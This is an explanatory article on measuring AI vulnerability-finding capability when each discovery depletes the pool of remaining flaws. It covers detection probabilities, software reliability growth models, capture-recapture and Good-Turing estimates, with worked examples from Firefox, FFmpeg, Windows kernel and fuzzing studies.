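# Measuring AI capability when each discovery depletes the pool of remaining findings

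## Why a count of new findings can mislead about ability

A discovery count is the number of valid, previously unknown items that a searcher reports. In AI evaluation, the searcher is usually a language model with software tools, and the items are usually security flaws in programs, although people also count the open mathematical problems that a system solves. Developers and journalists often treat these counts as evidence of ability.

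Engineers fix a flaw once they know about it, so the next system to search the same program cannot find it. This shrinks the pool of items left to discover in a given target, and the easy items tend to go first. Because of this shrinkage, called depletion, a later, better system can report fewer findings than an earlier, weaker one.

### Flaws, and the tools that find them

The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of disclosed software flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many of the best-known vulnerabilities involve memory. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, and programs in these languages can write past the end of the memory they have reserved. An attacker who controls the data written there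 can crash the program or sometimes take it over.

Each vulnerability in the catalogue has an identifier and a CVE record, which describes the flaw and names the affected products. Software vendors write many of these records themselves, but under the rules they may not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody expects to disclose. A vendor that fixes a flaw in its own code without disclosing it therefore shrinks the pool of remaining flaws without adding a record to the catalogue.

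A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software and watches for crashes. An AI bug-finding agent works more like a human reviewer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one used at the AI company Anthropic. The model starts in an isolated container that holds a program and its source code, with a short instruction to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, picks out a possible flaw, runs the program to test for it, and repeats. It then outputs either a statement that it found nothing or a bug report with an input that triggers the flaw. Another copy of the model checks whether the reported bug is real and worth attention. The tools, prompts and checks around a model make up its harness. A harness can include a fuzzer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes agents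 that set up fuzzers, run them and interpret the crashes.

Testers began asking models to find new vulnerabilities because older tests had stopped being informative. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers then built a harder test from old Firefox vulnerabilities. The next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them, but the testers could not tell how much of this was memory, since descriptions of the old flaws might have been in the training data. So they asked the model to find flaws in the current version of Firefox that nobody had reported and that it therefore could not have remembered.

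Carlini and colleagues also argue that the bugs remaining in major open-source programs are a good test, because people have audited these programs so often that almost all the trivial bugs are gone. Companies now cite counts of new findings when they launch products. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that when OpenAI presented its new security model in November 2026, it cited 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws and 948 exploits that raise a user's privileges on Linux.

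These are good reasons to believe that a system that finds such flaws has real skill, but much weaker reasons for ranking two systems that searched at different times. If earlier audits have removed the trivial bugs, each new system searches a harder pool than the one before it, so the two counts come from tests of different difficulty.

### What goes into a count

Call the chance that a given searcher, with a given effort, finds item *i* its detection probability, p(i). The expected number of new finds is the sum of these probabilities over the items still present:

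expected new finds = Σ p(i), for every item *i* still in the pool

The formula holds even when the finds depend on one another, because expectations still add. It also shows why a count is a poor measure of skill. Skill affects the probabilities, but the count also depends on the size of the pool, effort, what earlier searchers removed, and the rules for validating and deduplicating reports.

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain to be found in real software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI vulnerability research, grades systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, because a reviewer can check every delivered result, while the vulnerabilities a system misses remain unknown. A count of findings therefore can't be converted into a share of the total, and one model's lead over another can depend on which software is tested. *Benchmarking Open-Ended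 Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on twelve components of one fixed Windows build. In three components that read disk images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 99 bugs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 39. In the other nine, each of these two models found 17, so a test on only those nine would have shown them as equal. The figures cannot show whether the three disk-image components held more bugs or easier ones.

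The chance of finding an item depends on both the searcher and the item. CSET notes that simple pattern matching can uncover some flaws, while automated tools struggle with those that arise from business logic or from long sequences of states across several components. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that shows how much two methods can differ. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame with a 32-bit counter but stores the numbers in a table of 16-bit entries, in which the value 65,535 means "no slice here". A slice's number can be confused with that marker only if a frame contains 65,536 slices, and real video uses a handful. A fuzzer that alters ordinary files has almost no chance of building such a frame, but a reader of the code can notice the mismatch between the counter and the table.

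The flaw had been in the code for 16 years, but Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a bug's age does not measure how difficult it is to find. An old bug may be in code that nobody cared about, or someone may have known of it privately. Neither fuzzers nor AI tools are simply stronger than the other. *Fuzzers vs. AI*, a comparison by Google's Project Zero vulnerability researchers on Chrome's JavaScript engine, concluded that a substantial portion of the flaws could be found by one method but not the other.

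The count also depends on the harness. Kim and colleagues removed the server that gave GPT-6 Sol access to a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code into readable instructions. The model went from finding an average of 70 unique bugs to 23, with the same budget and pool of bugs.

More effort raises the chance of finding each item, though unevenly. If one run finds an item with probability q, and runs are independent, then n runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A flaw with a 1 per cent chance of being found per run has a 63 per cent chance of being found within a hundred runs. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and obtained several dozen findings. The run that produced the most serious finding cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the full cost of the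 finding includes the runs that failed.

More effort can also change the apparent gap between two systems. Kim and colleagues gave each model three million output tokens (units of generated text) per component. In successive thirds of that budget, xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1 unique bugs, while GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43. Sol had found less than three times as many bugs as Grok after the first third and more than four times as many by the end, although nobody had fixed any bugs in between. Grok seems to have found nearly everything within its reach, meaning the part of the pool that a searcher could find with unlimited effort, at least with that harness.

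A count also depends on what qualifies as a finding. Ben Asher and colleagues sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 unique reports from two weeks of work over nearly 6,000 files. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real bugs. After review, Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, 14 of high severity. Any of these three numbers could be reported as the headline result. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that fewer than one report in five became an accepted vulnerability, and they ask that publications report the numbers of candidates, submissions and accepted findings separately.

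The treatment of duplicates can change the count just as much. The seven models tested by Kim and colleagues submitted 334 reports, of which 58 failed validation and 28 repeated a bug that the same model had already reported. The remaining 248 still count a bug twice if two models found it. The count also depends on how reports are matched to the same bug. In a test with 48 reports of ten known bugs, an AI judge that grouped reports by root cause recovered the ten. Grouping them by the chain of function calls at the moment of the crash, a common shortcut in fuzzing, gave twenty.

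Under the CVE Program's conventions, flaws that engineers can fix independently should get separate identifiers, products that share the same vulnerable code share one, and a flaw left behind by an incomplete fix may get a new identifier or keep the old one. A 2026 Windows flaw left behind by an incomplete fix received a new identifier, so it adds one to the catalogue. A researcher at Project Zero writes that he and 14 others reported it, so it would add fifteen to a total of individual researchers' finds. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) avoids that inflation by giving each of N credited finders 1/N of a vulnerability.

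### Two tools and one pool

Earlier searching lowers the expected count of new findings without changing the searcher's ability, because it removes findings from the pool, starting with the easiest. The security writer Bruce Schneier expects AI systems to clear up the obvious flaws and leave the subtle ones (*Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier on Security). A heavily searched program can then yield very little, as when a scan of the data-transfer program curl found one vulnerability.

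Suppose a pool holds 60 easy items and 40 hard ones. Tool A finds each easy item with probability 0.8 and each hard item with probability 0.1. Tool B is better at both, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.4. Tool A searches first, engineers fix everything it finds, and then B searches what is left. The table gives expected numbers.

| Items | At the start | A finds | Left after the fixes | B finds after A | B would find in the untouched pool |
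|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 48 | 12 | 11.4 | 57 |
| Hard | 40 | 4 | 36 | 14.4 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 48 | 25.8 | 73 |

On an untouched pool, B would find 73 items and A would find 52. But because B searched after A, it reports only about 26 new findings, half of A's total, and a reader who saw only the two counts would wrongly rank A above B.

B finds about 47 fewer items than it would have in the original pool, for two reasons. The first is that only 48 of the 100 items remain. If those 48 had the original mix of easy and hard items, B would find 73 per cent of them, or about 35, which is 38 fewer than in the full pool. The second is that the remaining items are harder on average. Hard items made up 40 per cent of the original pool and make up 75 per cent of what is left, which lowers B's average detection probability from 0.73 to about 0.54 and reduces its finds by another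 9. A correction that allowed only for the number of items removed would still underrate B.

The number of new findings each tool reports depends on which one searches first. If B had gone first, it would have reported 73 and A only about 5, though the two together find about 78 items in either order. B also keeps its advantage on the 48 items left after A's search, where a fresh, independent run of A would find about 13, roughly half of what B finds. Corrections for earlier searching are meant to estimate this kind of advantage when nobody has run both tools on the same pool.

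The figure of 26 assumes that the tools are independent within each class, so that whether A finds a particular easy item is unrelated to B's chance of finding it, and likewise for hard items. Real tools may well break this assumption, because "easy" and "hard" are coarse labels and the easiest of the easy items are probably easy for both tools. Even then, B's count of new finds stays far below 52. B makes 21 new finds if it finds everything that A found, and 28 if its misses fall as far as possible on items that A had already found.

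### New items enter the pool

New items appear between searches as developers add features, rewrite old parts and make some incomplete fixes, as with the Windows flaw that fifteen people reported. This replenishment counteracts depletion. In the example, about 36 new items with the original mix of easy and hard would raise B's expected count from 26 to 52, the same as A's. AI may speed up replenishment as well as the search. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that the software AI systems write on demand is generally full of vulnerabilities.

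New code can distort a comparison in the opposite direction. A tool that has not improved will report more findings if it returns to a program after a large, careless rewrite. A rising count is therefore no more reliable a guide to ability than a falling one, unless the tester knows how much of the code is new. Lbath and colleagues roughly account for this with a separate grade for systems that reach expert precision in code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years. In their review, it is still an open question whether searching removes flaws from real software faster than new code adds them.

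## Models of how fault discovery slows as testing goes on

In the early 1970s, software engineers faced the problem of a shrinking pool of findings as they tried to decide when to stop testing a program. Failures (wrong results from a running program) became rarer as engineers fixed the faults (mistakes in the code) that caused them, and the pattern of the slowdown seemed to indicate how many faults remained. Engineers call the equations for this pattern software reliability growth models. Researchers later applied the same equations to vulnerabilities.

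### When all faults are equally easy to find

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. A program starts with N faults, and each of them causes failures at the same rate φ, for example per hour of running time. When a fault causes a failure, the programmers remove it at once and completely. Before the i-th failure they have removed i − 1 faults, so the program's failure rate λᵢ is

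λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

The failure rate is φ times the number of faults left. A program with 100 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour fails about once an hour at first, and about once every two hours after 50 fixes. Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, in *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, list further assumptions that this model shares with its successors: testers notice every failure, repairs introduce no new faults, and the test inputs are a random, representative sample of the inputs the program will receive in use.

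Under these assumptions, the chance that a particular fault has shown itself by time t is 1 − e^(−φt). This is the continuous form of the formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, used the same curve but treated failures as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random around an average rate that changes over time. The expected number of faults found by time t is

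m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected number of faults that endless testing would find, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault is found. Testing finds new faults at the rate abe^(−bt), which is b multiplied by the number left to find, a − m(t). This rate never quite reaches zero, supposedly because some repairs fail and the fault recurs. Geurts and colleagues consider the exponential form arbitrary and suggest treating the model as a convenient approximation to the older one.

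To use either model, a tester fits the curve to the failures seen so far and reads off the predicted total number of failures. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives an example with 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. The best-fitting exponential curve has a total of 105, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 101 and 115, so about seven failures should remain. These limits are valid only if the model is right, and the model's early record was poor.

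Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, tested Jelinski and Moranda's model on real failure data. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting the model, sometimes estimated that a program had infinitely many faults. This happens whenever the waiting times between failures show no upward trend, and in one system it persisted for the first 150 failures. In another system the estimate was too low. From the 25th failure onwards, it equalled the number of faults already found, which implied that no faults remained, but the program then failed again. The model's predictions were too optimistic in almost every data set they analysed.

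On a graph of the failure rate against the number of faults fixed, the model is a straight line that starts at Nφ on the vertical axis and reaches zero at N on the horizontal axis. Early data all lie near the left end, so they determine the starting height well, but a small error in the slope moves the right end a long way. This is partly why testers can learn the product Nφ quite early, while N remains uncertain until they have found nearly all the faults. The same difficulty arises when a tester tries to work out why a new tool finds more faults than an old one.

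### When some faults are much easier to find than others

Littlewood and Sofer obtained better predictions on all the data sets they compared by changing the fitting method. But they also doubted the assumption that every fix improves a program by the same amount, which Littlewood (1981) had already replaced in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*. In his model, each fault causes failures at its own rate, and the faults with the highest rates tend to appear first, so early fixes tend to improve the program more than later ones.

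Littlewood drew the rates from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, with a shape α and a second parameter β that sets the scale. If testers have found n of the N faults by time t, the failure rate is

λ(t) = α(N − n) / (β + t)

The numerator counts the remaining faults, as before. The denominator grows with time because a fault that has stayed hidden for long probably has a low rate. Each surviving fault has an average rate of α/(β + t), which falls even when nobody finds anything. The same change in difficulty occurred in the earlier example of tools A and B, where hard items made up a growing share of the pool.

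Faults in the same company's software can cause failures at very different rates. Edward Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. IBM could learn of such faults because many customers ran the same software, and a thousand machines accumulate 60,000 months in five years. Adams also found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of high-rate faults, which turned up early in the life of the code. Ladkin puts the practical limit of statistical testing at faults that cause a failure at least once in about 100,000 hours, which is more than 400 times the rate of the rare faults in Adams's data.

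Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how a mixture of common and rare faults affects the speed of discovery. Suppose a fault makes a fraction E of random tests fail. It survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), so it contributes Ee^(−Et) to the expected failure rate after t tests. By then, faults with E far above 1/t have almost certainly been removed, and those with E far below 1/t rarely cause a failure, so most failures come from faults with E close to 1/t. As testing continues, the failures therefore come from rarer and rarer faults.

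If each tenfold range of E holds about the same number of faults, the band always contains a similar number, each with a rate of about 1/t. The program's failure rate is then

failure rate ≈ k/t

where k is a constant that depends on how many faults each range holds. Each fault separately has an exponential chance of survival, but the sum over all of them declines much more slowly. Under this rule every doubling of the total testing time brings the same number of finds. If testers find 20 faults between week 1 and week 2, they can expect 20 more by week 4 and another 20 by week 8. An exponential curve would have flattened out. The slow decline also explains a rule of thumb in safety engineering, that a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours without failing.

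Brady and colleagues used methods from statistical thermodynamics to argue that large programs should follow this k/t curve over a wide range of testing times. No single fault can contribute more than 1/(et) to the failure rate at time t, where e is about 2.72, so N faults can never produce a rate above N/(et), whatever their mix of rates. For a program to stay near a k/t curve, its faults must also have a suitable spread of rates. If all N faults are identical, the failure rate stays within the limit but falls exponentially. Adams's measurements matched the required spread among the rarer faults but followed a steeper curve among the more frequent ones.

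Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, had already proposed a curve with this slow decline. They assumed that each fix lowers the failure rate by a constant percentage, so that early fixes achieve more in absolute terms. The expected number of failures by time t is

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

where ln is the natural logarithm, λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, and θ sets the size of the percentage. With θ = 0.01, each fix lowers the rate by about 1 per cent. The failure rate at time t is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt), which after long testing is close to 1/(θt), the k/t curve again. Littlewood's formula also comes close to it when α is small, which means that the rates are very unequal. The logarithmic curve has no maximum, so a tester who fits it gets no estimate of the total number of faults. Musa and Ackerman recommend it for programs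 whose users rely on some functions far more than others.

### Fitting the curves to vulnerability records

When Wood compared nine growth models on test data from the computer maker Tandem in 1996, the simple exponential did best. This is probably because a system test is short compared with the time rare faults take to appear. The exponential can therefore fit the test period well and still be badly wrong about the years that follow.

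In Wood's study at Tandem, the models gave credible results when he measured testing by how long the program had run, but not when he used calendar time or the number of test cases. Musa and Ackerman had explained that running time matters because software can fail only when it is executed. Public vulnerability records have dates but no hours of effort, so anyone who fits a curve to them has to use calendar time, which didn't work in Wood's study.

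Alhazmi and Malaiya designed a model for such records, and applied vulnerability discovery models to the Apache and IIS web servers. Their curve is S-shaped. If y is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t, then

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

where dy/dt is the rate of discovery, B is the total that people will eventually find, and A is a constant. The factor B − y is the depletion that Jelinski and Moranda described. The factor Ay stands for growing attention, on the idea that a product becomes better known and more attractive to attackers as time passes. Discovery starts slowly, is fastest when half of the vulnerabilities have come to light, and then declines.

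In this equation, only depletion can slow discovery. Attention can only rise, since y never falls, so any decline in the fitted curve must come from the factor B − y. In practice, discovery may also slow because researchers have moved on to a newer product, leaving as many undiscovered flaws in the old one as before. A record of dates cannot distinguish the two causes. Early data also do not determine B. While y is still small compared with B, the curve is almost exactly exponential growth at the rate AB, and many different pairs of A and B give the same product.

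### A faster tool with a smaller count

If testers know how much effort went into a search, a fitted curve can show an improvement that isn't visible in the raw counts. Suppose a tool follows Goel and Okumoto's model with a = 200 and b = 0.1 a week. In ten weeks it finds 200(1 − e^(−1)), or about 126 faults, and the programmers fix them all. The testers then switch to a new tool that can find the same faults as the old one three times as fast, so b rises to 0.3. In the next ten weeks it finds 95 per cent of the remaining 74 faults, or about 70.

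As with tools A and B, the raw totals (126 for the old tool and 70 for the new one) rank the tools in the wrong order. Starting from the same remaining pool, the old tool would have found 47 faults in those ten weeks. The new tool found about 50% more, and even this understates how much faster it is, because it had almost emptied the pool by the end.

The weekly pattern reveals the speed itself. The table gives the expected finds in periods of five weeks, rounded to whole numbers.

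| Weeks | Old tool throughout | New tool from week 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 79 | 79 |
| 6–10 | 48 | 48 |
| 11–15 | 29 | 57 |
| 16–20 | 18 | 13 |

On an exponential curve, the number of faults found in one five-week period divided by the number found in the next equals e^(5b). This gives b = 0.1 for the old tool (79/48) and b = 0.3 for the new tool (57/13). The tester does not need to know a in advance. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 74 faults in the pool that the new tool was searching, which agrees with the number that the old tool should have left behind.

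Real counts would scatter around these averages. If they follow a Poisson process, the standard errors of the two estimates are roughly 0.04 and 0.06 a week, so a difference of 0.2 would be detectable. With a pool a tenth of this size, the difference would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

The comparison also depends on the choice of curve. A logarithmic curve can pass through the same two early points as the exponential, 79 finds by week 5 and 126 by week 10, but it predicts that the old tool will make 61 finds in the next ten weeks instead of 47. By the end of a year, the logarithmic total is 288 and still rising, while the exponential has levelled off at 199. If a new tool reported 61 finds in those ten weeks, it would look clearly better than the old one under the exponential curve but no better under the logarithmic one. Ten weeks of data from the old tool would not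 be enough to tell which curve was right.

### Speed and reach

In these models, a is the reach of a search and b is its speed, so a depends on the search method as well as the program. The example made the new tool faster but left its reach unchanged, so a stayed at 200. A new kind of tool may change both, which undermines the models' basic assumption that the tests stay statistically the same throughout. For instance, a fuzzer has practically no chance of finding the flaw in FFmpeg's slice counter, but a tool that reads code can find it. No curve fitted to the fuzzer's results could have included that flaw in the total.

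Suppose instead that the new tool works at the old speed, b = 0.1, but can find 37 faults that the old tool could not. Its pool at week 11 is then 111 faults instead of 74, and in ten weeks it finds 70, the same total as the faster tool. But it finds 44 in the first five weeks and 26 in the next five, while the faster tool finds 57 and 13. Ten weeks of fairly large counts may be enough to tell the two cases apart.

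A two-week trial is too short to tell whether a new tool is faster or has a larger pool of faults to find. In the first week after the switch, the faster tool, with a pool of 74, finds 19 faults. A tool with the old speed and a pool of 200 would also find 19. In the second week the faster tool would find about 14 and the other about 17, but chance alone moves counts of this size by about 4 in either direction. The two weeks of data therefore fit both tools about equally well, even though the first will soon run out of faults and the second will go on to find 200. Early results determine only the product of the pool and the speed. Littlewood and Sofer described the same problem for Nφ, and it recurs each time a new tool starts work.

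Discoveries can jump after a change of tool even if the new tool is no better. Brady and colleagues report that it is common in software firms for a team to test a program until it hardly ever fails, then pass it to another tester, who quickly finds several important bugs. The second tester need not be more skilled, because each tester concentrates on certain parts and uses of the program. In the k/t formula, k grows with the size of the area that the tests cover. Brady and colleagues conclude that test teams are more efficient working in parallel than one after another, since each team then finds bugs more often.

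Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, studied a similar distinction for AI systems that look for vulnerabilities. They used a power law, in which the rate of discovery R after t weeks is

R = C·t^(−s)

C is the initial rate, and the exponent s measures how much harder each new find is than the last. With s = 1 this is the k/t curve. The total number of flaws found levels off if s is above 1 and otherwise keeps growing. In earlier experiments, s was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and near 0.4 for the people in a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Lohn and Jackson call a searcher with a low exponent creative, because it keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones have gone.

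Lohn and Jackson took the bug bounty group as a baseline, with C at about 6 and s at 0.4, and imagined two AI systems. The fast system works ten times as fast, so its C is 60 and its s is unchanged. The creative system keeps the human C, but its s is ten times smaller, at 0.04. After a year, the formula gives about 12 finds a week for the fast system and 5 for the creative one. The creative system's weekly rate overtakes the fast one's only after some 600 weeks (more than eleven years), so the fast system would come first in any trial of realistic length, even though its rate declines far more quickly. The parameters come from rough conversions of other people's data, so the date of the crossing means little, but this problem with short trials does not depend on it. Lohn and Jackson also point out that a large C may reflect a good tester or a program full of flaws, so this curve does not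 separate the tester's skill from the number of flaws either.

### When new faults keep arriving

All of these models describe a program that gains no new faults during the search. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, argues that this suits stable software but not systems that developers change all the time. His main interest is whether organisations can repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, but the first part of his model concerns the pool itself. For one system, in slightly simplified notation, it is

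dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

U is the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, and dU/dt is its rate of change. New ones arrive at the rate η through new code, updated components and configuration changes. Some disappear undiscovered at the rate χ because developers rewrite or retire the code. The middle term, kλU, is the rate of discovery. λ is the rate at which ordinary methods find each remaining vulnerability, and it depends on effort, how much of the system is exposed, and the quality of the search. The factor k, which is at least 1, is the speed-up from AI (unrelated to the k in k/t). Only a fraction θ of the discoveries are real and worth acting on, so the useful count grows at the rate θkλU.

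If η and χ are zero, the equation reduces to the exponential decline of the older models. If vulnerabilities keep arriving at a steady rate, the pool shrinks or grows until arrivals and removals balance. At that point dU/dt is zero, and

kλU = η − χ

The left side is the rate of discovery. In the long run, then, the number of finds per week depends on how fast developers add vulnerabilities and how many disappear without being found. If χ is constant, a faster tool doesn't change that number and only keeps the pool smaller. Faghani describes a temporary shock while AI drains a large stock of old flaws, followed by a persistent floor.

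Using the earlier numbers, suppose a tool with a speed of 0.1 a week searches a program that gains 8 vulnerabilities a week, and none disappear before being found. The pool settles at 80, and the tool finds 8 a week indefinitely. A replacement three times as fast finds 24 a week at first, but its rate immediately starts to fall as the pool shrinks towards 27. It reports about 131 finds in its first ten weeks and 83 in the next ten, before also settling at 8 a week. Tripling the speed produces a one-time gain of 53 finds.

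If developers' rewrites remove some flaws before anyone finds them, a faster tool keeps a small lasting advantage because it finds more flaws before they are removed. Suppose that rewriting removes 5 per cent of the pool each week. The old tool then settles at 5.3 finds a week and the new tool at 6.9, so tripling the speed raises the steady rate by less than a third.

This affects Faghani's proposal to estimate k from the increase in findings when an organisation adds AI to its usual methods. By his equation, that works only while both methods are applied to the same pool. In the example without rewriting, the measured increase is threefold on the first day and close to zero after half a year. Another limitation is that the model treats all vulnerabilities in a system as equally easy to find, as Jelinski and Moranda did. Faghani has so far tested it only in simulations with invented parameters,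 covering 260 connected systems over 70 time steps.

The equation has no term for reach, but an example shows its effect. Suppose that developers add 10 vulnerabilities a week, of which the old tool can find only 8. The other 2 accumulate unseen, reaching about 1,000 over ten years. A new tool that can find all 10 first works through that backlog, which may take a long time and produce a very high count. It then continues at 10 finds a week, where the old tool would have stayed at 8. If the pool refills steadily and rewriting the code removes no vulnerabilities, only greater reach permanently raises the weekly count.

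## Estimating how much is left from repeat findings

Growth models estimate the size of a pool from how quickly discovery slows down. Ecologists can rarely see all the animals they want to count, so they use repeat catches instead. The same idea applies to software: if two people search a program separately, the more their reported flaws overlap, the fewer flaws probably remain.

### Two searches of the same pool

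In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) explains the method with frogs in a pond. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and puts them back. A week later she catches 62 frogs, 6 of them marked. If the marked frogs have mixed with the others, they should make up the same share of the second catch as of the whole population. The 41 marked frogs are therefore about 6/62 of the population, so the pond holds about 424 frogs.

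In software, the first searcher's list takes the place of the marks. Suppose the first searcher finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂, and m items are on both lists. The second searcher has then found a share m/n₁ of the first one's items. If those items are typical of the pool, the second searcher has found the same share of all N items in it:

n₂/N = m/n₁, and therefore N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one searcher finds 40 items and a second finds 30, with 12 in common, the second has found 30 per cent of the first one's items. Its 30 items should therefore be 30 per cent of the whole pool, which makes the pool 100. Together the two found 58 different items, so about 42 remain. The searchers do not have to be equally good, and in this example the first found 40 per cent of the pool and the second 30 per cent.

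The formula gives no answer when the lists have nothing in common, and it tends to come out too high when the overlap is small. If chance had produced 6 shared items instead of 12, the estimate would have doubled to 200, but 18 shared items would have lowered it only to 67. Chapman's correction reduces this bias by adding one to each count:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives 97 for the two searchers, and 377 instead of 424 for the frogs. The standard error for the two searchers is about 16, so that estimate is rough even if every assumption holds.

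The estimate assumes that the pool stays the same between the two searches. For software, this means running both searchers on the same frozen version. Someone must also recognise when two reports describe the same flaw. If a reviewer missed 3 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

Researchers brought capture-recapture from ecology to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues. In an inspection, several people read the same document or code and list its faults. Geer describes an early study at Bell Labs, where Vander Wiel and Votta wanted to know how many design faults the reviewers had missed. They could not arrange enough real reviews to test the method, so they simulated reviews in which some faults were harder to find than others. They recommended grouping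 faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, as long as some of the faults in the group had been found by more than one reviewer.

In practice, the estimates tended to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it puts the number of undiscovered faults at about the number that only one inspector found.

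### Two passes with the finds removed

If engineers fix everything the first searcher found before the second begins, the two lists cannot overlap. The drop in the number of finds can then take the place of the overlap. Suppose each pass finds the same fraction p of whatever is in the pool. The first pass finds n₁ = pN, and the second finds n₂ = p(N − n₁). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives n₁ − n₂ = pn₁, so

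p = (n₁ − n₂)/n₁, and N = n₁/p = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the first pass finds 50 items and the second finds 30 more, then p, the share of the remaining items that each pass finds, is 0.4, and the pool held 125 items at the start. This is the exponential growth model with only two periods.

The removal estimate is sensitive to chance because it divides by the difference between two counts. With 75 items left and p = 0.4, the second pass will often find 4 more or 4 fewer than 30. A second count of 34 would give an estimated pool of 156, and a count of 26 would give 104.

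Geer suggests treating a product's published patches as removals from its pool of flaws. If patches keep coming at a constant rate, he writes, flaws may be too dense for removals to make a difference. But the method assumes that no new flaws are added, and a steady supply of new ones would produce the same constant rate, even in a small pool.

### Items found once and items found twice

Repeating a search many times gives a tester more information than two lists do, because it shows how often each item turns up. Items that turn up often are easy to find and reveal little about the ones still missing. The most informative items are those found once (singletons) or twice (doubletons).

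Suppose that repeated runs of an AI agent on a frozen snapshot produce 90 valid reports of 30 different flaws. Twelve of the flaws appear in one report each and six appear in two. To estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw, imagine shuffling the 90 reports and drawing one. Its flaw is missing from the other 89 reports only if it is one of the 12 singletons. The chance of that is 12/90, or about 13 per cent. In general, with f₁ singletons among n reports,

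chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁/n

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, traces to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. It measures how soon the next discovery is likely to come, not how many discoveries remain. If a program still contained a thousand undiscovered flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the next report, the chance of a new find in that report would be only about one in a thousand.

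The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number of undiscovered items. Suppose an item turns up λ times on average in a search of a given length. If finds occur at random, the item has a probability e^(−λ) of never appearing, λe^(−λ) of appearing once, and λ²e^(−λ)/2 of appearing twice. Adding these probabilities over all items gives the expected numbers f₀, f₁ and f₂ of items seen never, once and twice. A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then shows that f₁² cannot exceed f₀ × 2f₂, so

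f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

In the example, at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 flaws remain, so the pool contains at least 42. The bound is exact if every item is equally easy to find. The more the items differ in how easy they are to find, the further the true number can exceed the bound. There is no matching upper bound, because any number of extremely rare items could be missing without noticeably changing the tallies.

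### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

Fuzzers suit these methods well because they can run millions of inputs a day. Böhme treats each generated input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and the program's behaviour on that input as its species. Crashes are too rare to give useful tallies, so his main example of a species is a path, the route that an input takes through the code. If no input has crashed the program so far, the first one that does will belong to a new species. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a vulnerability, which Böhme calls the residual risk.

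He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The table gives the state of the search after 12 and 24 hours, with the total number of paths calculated from Chao's formula.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
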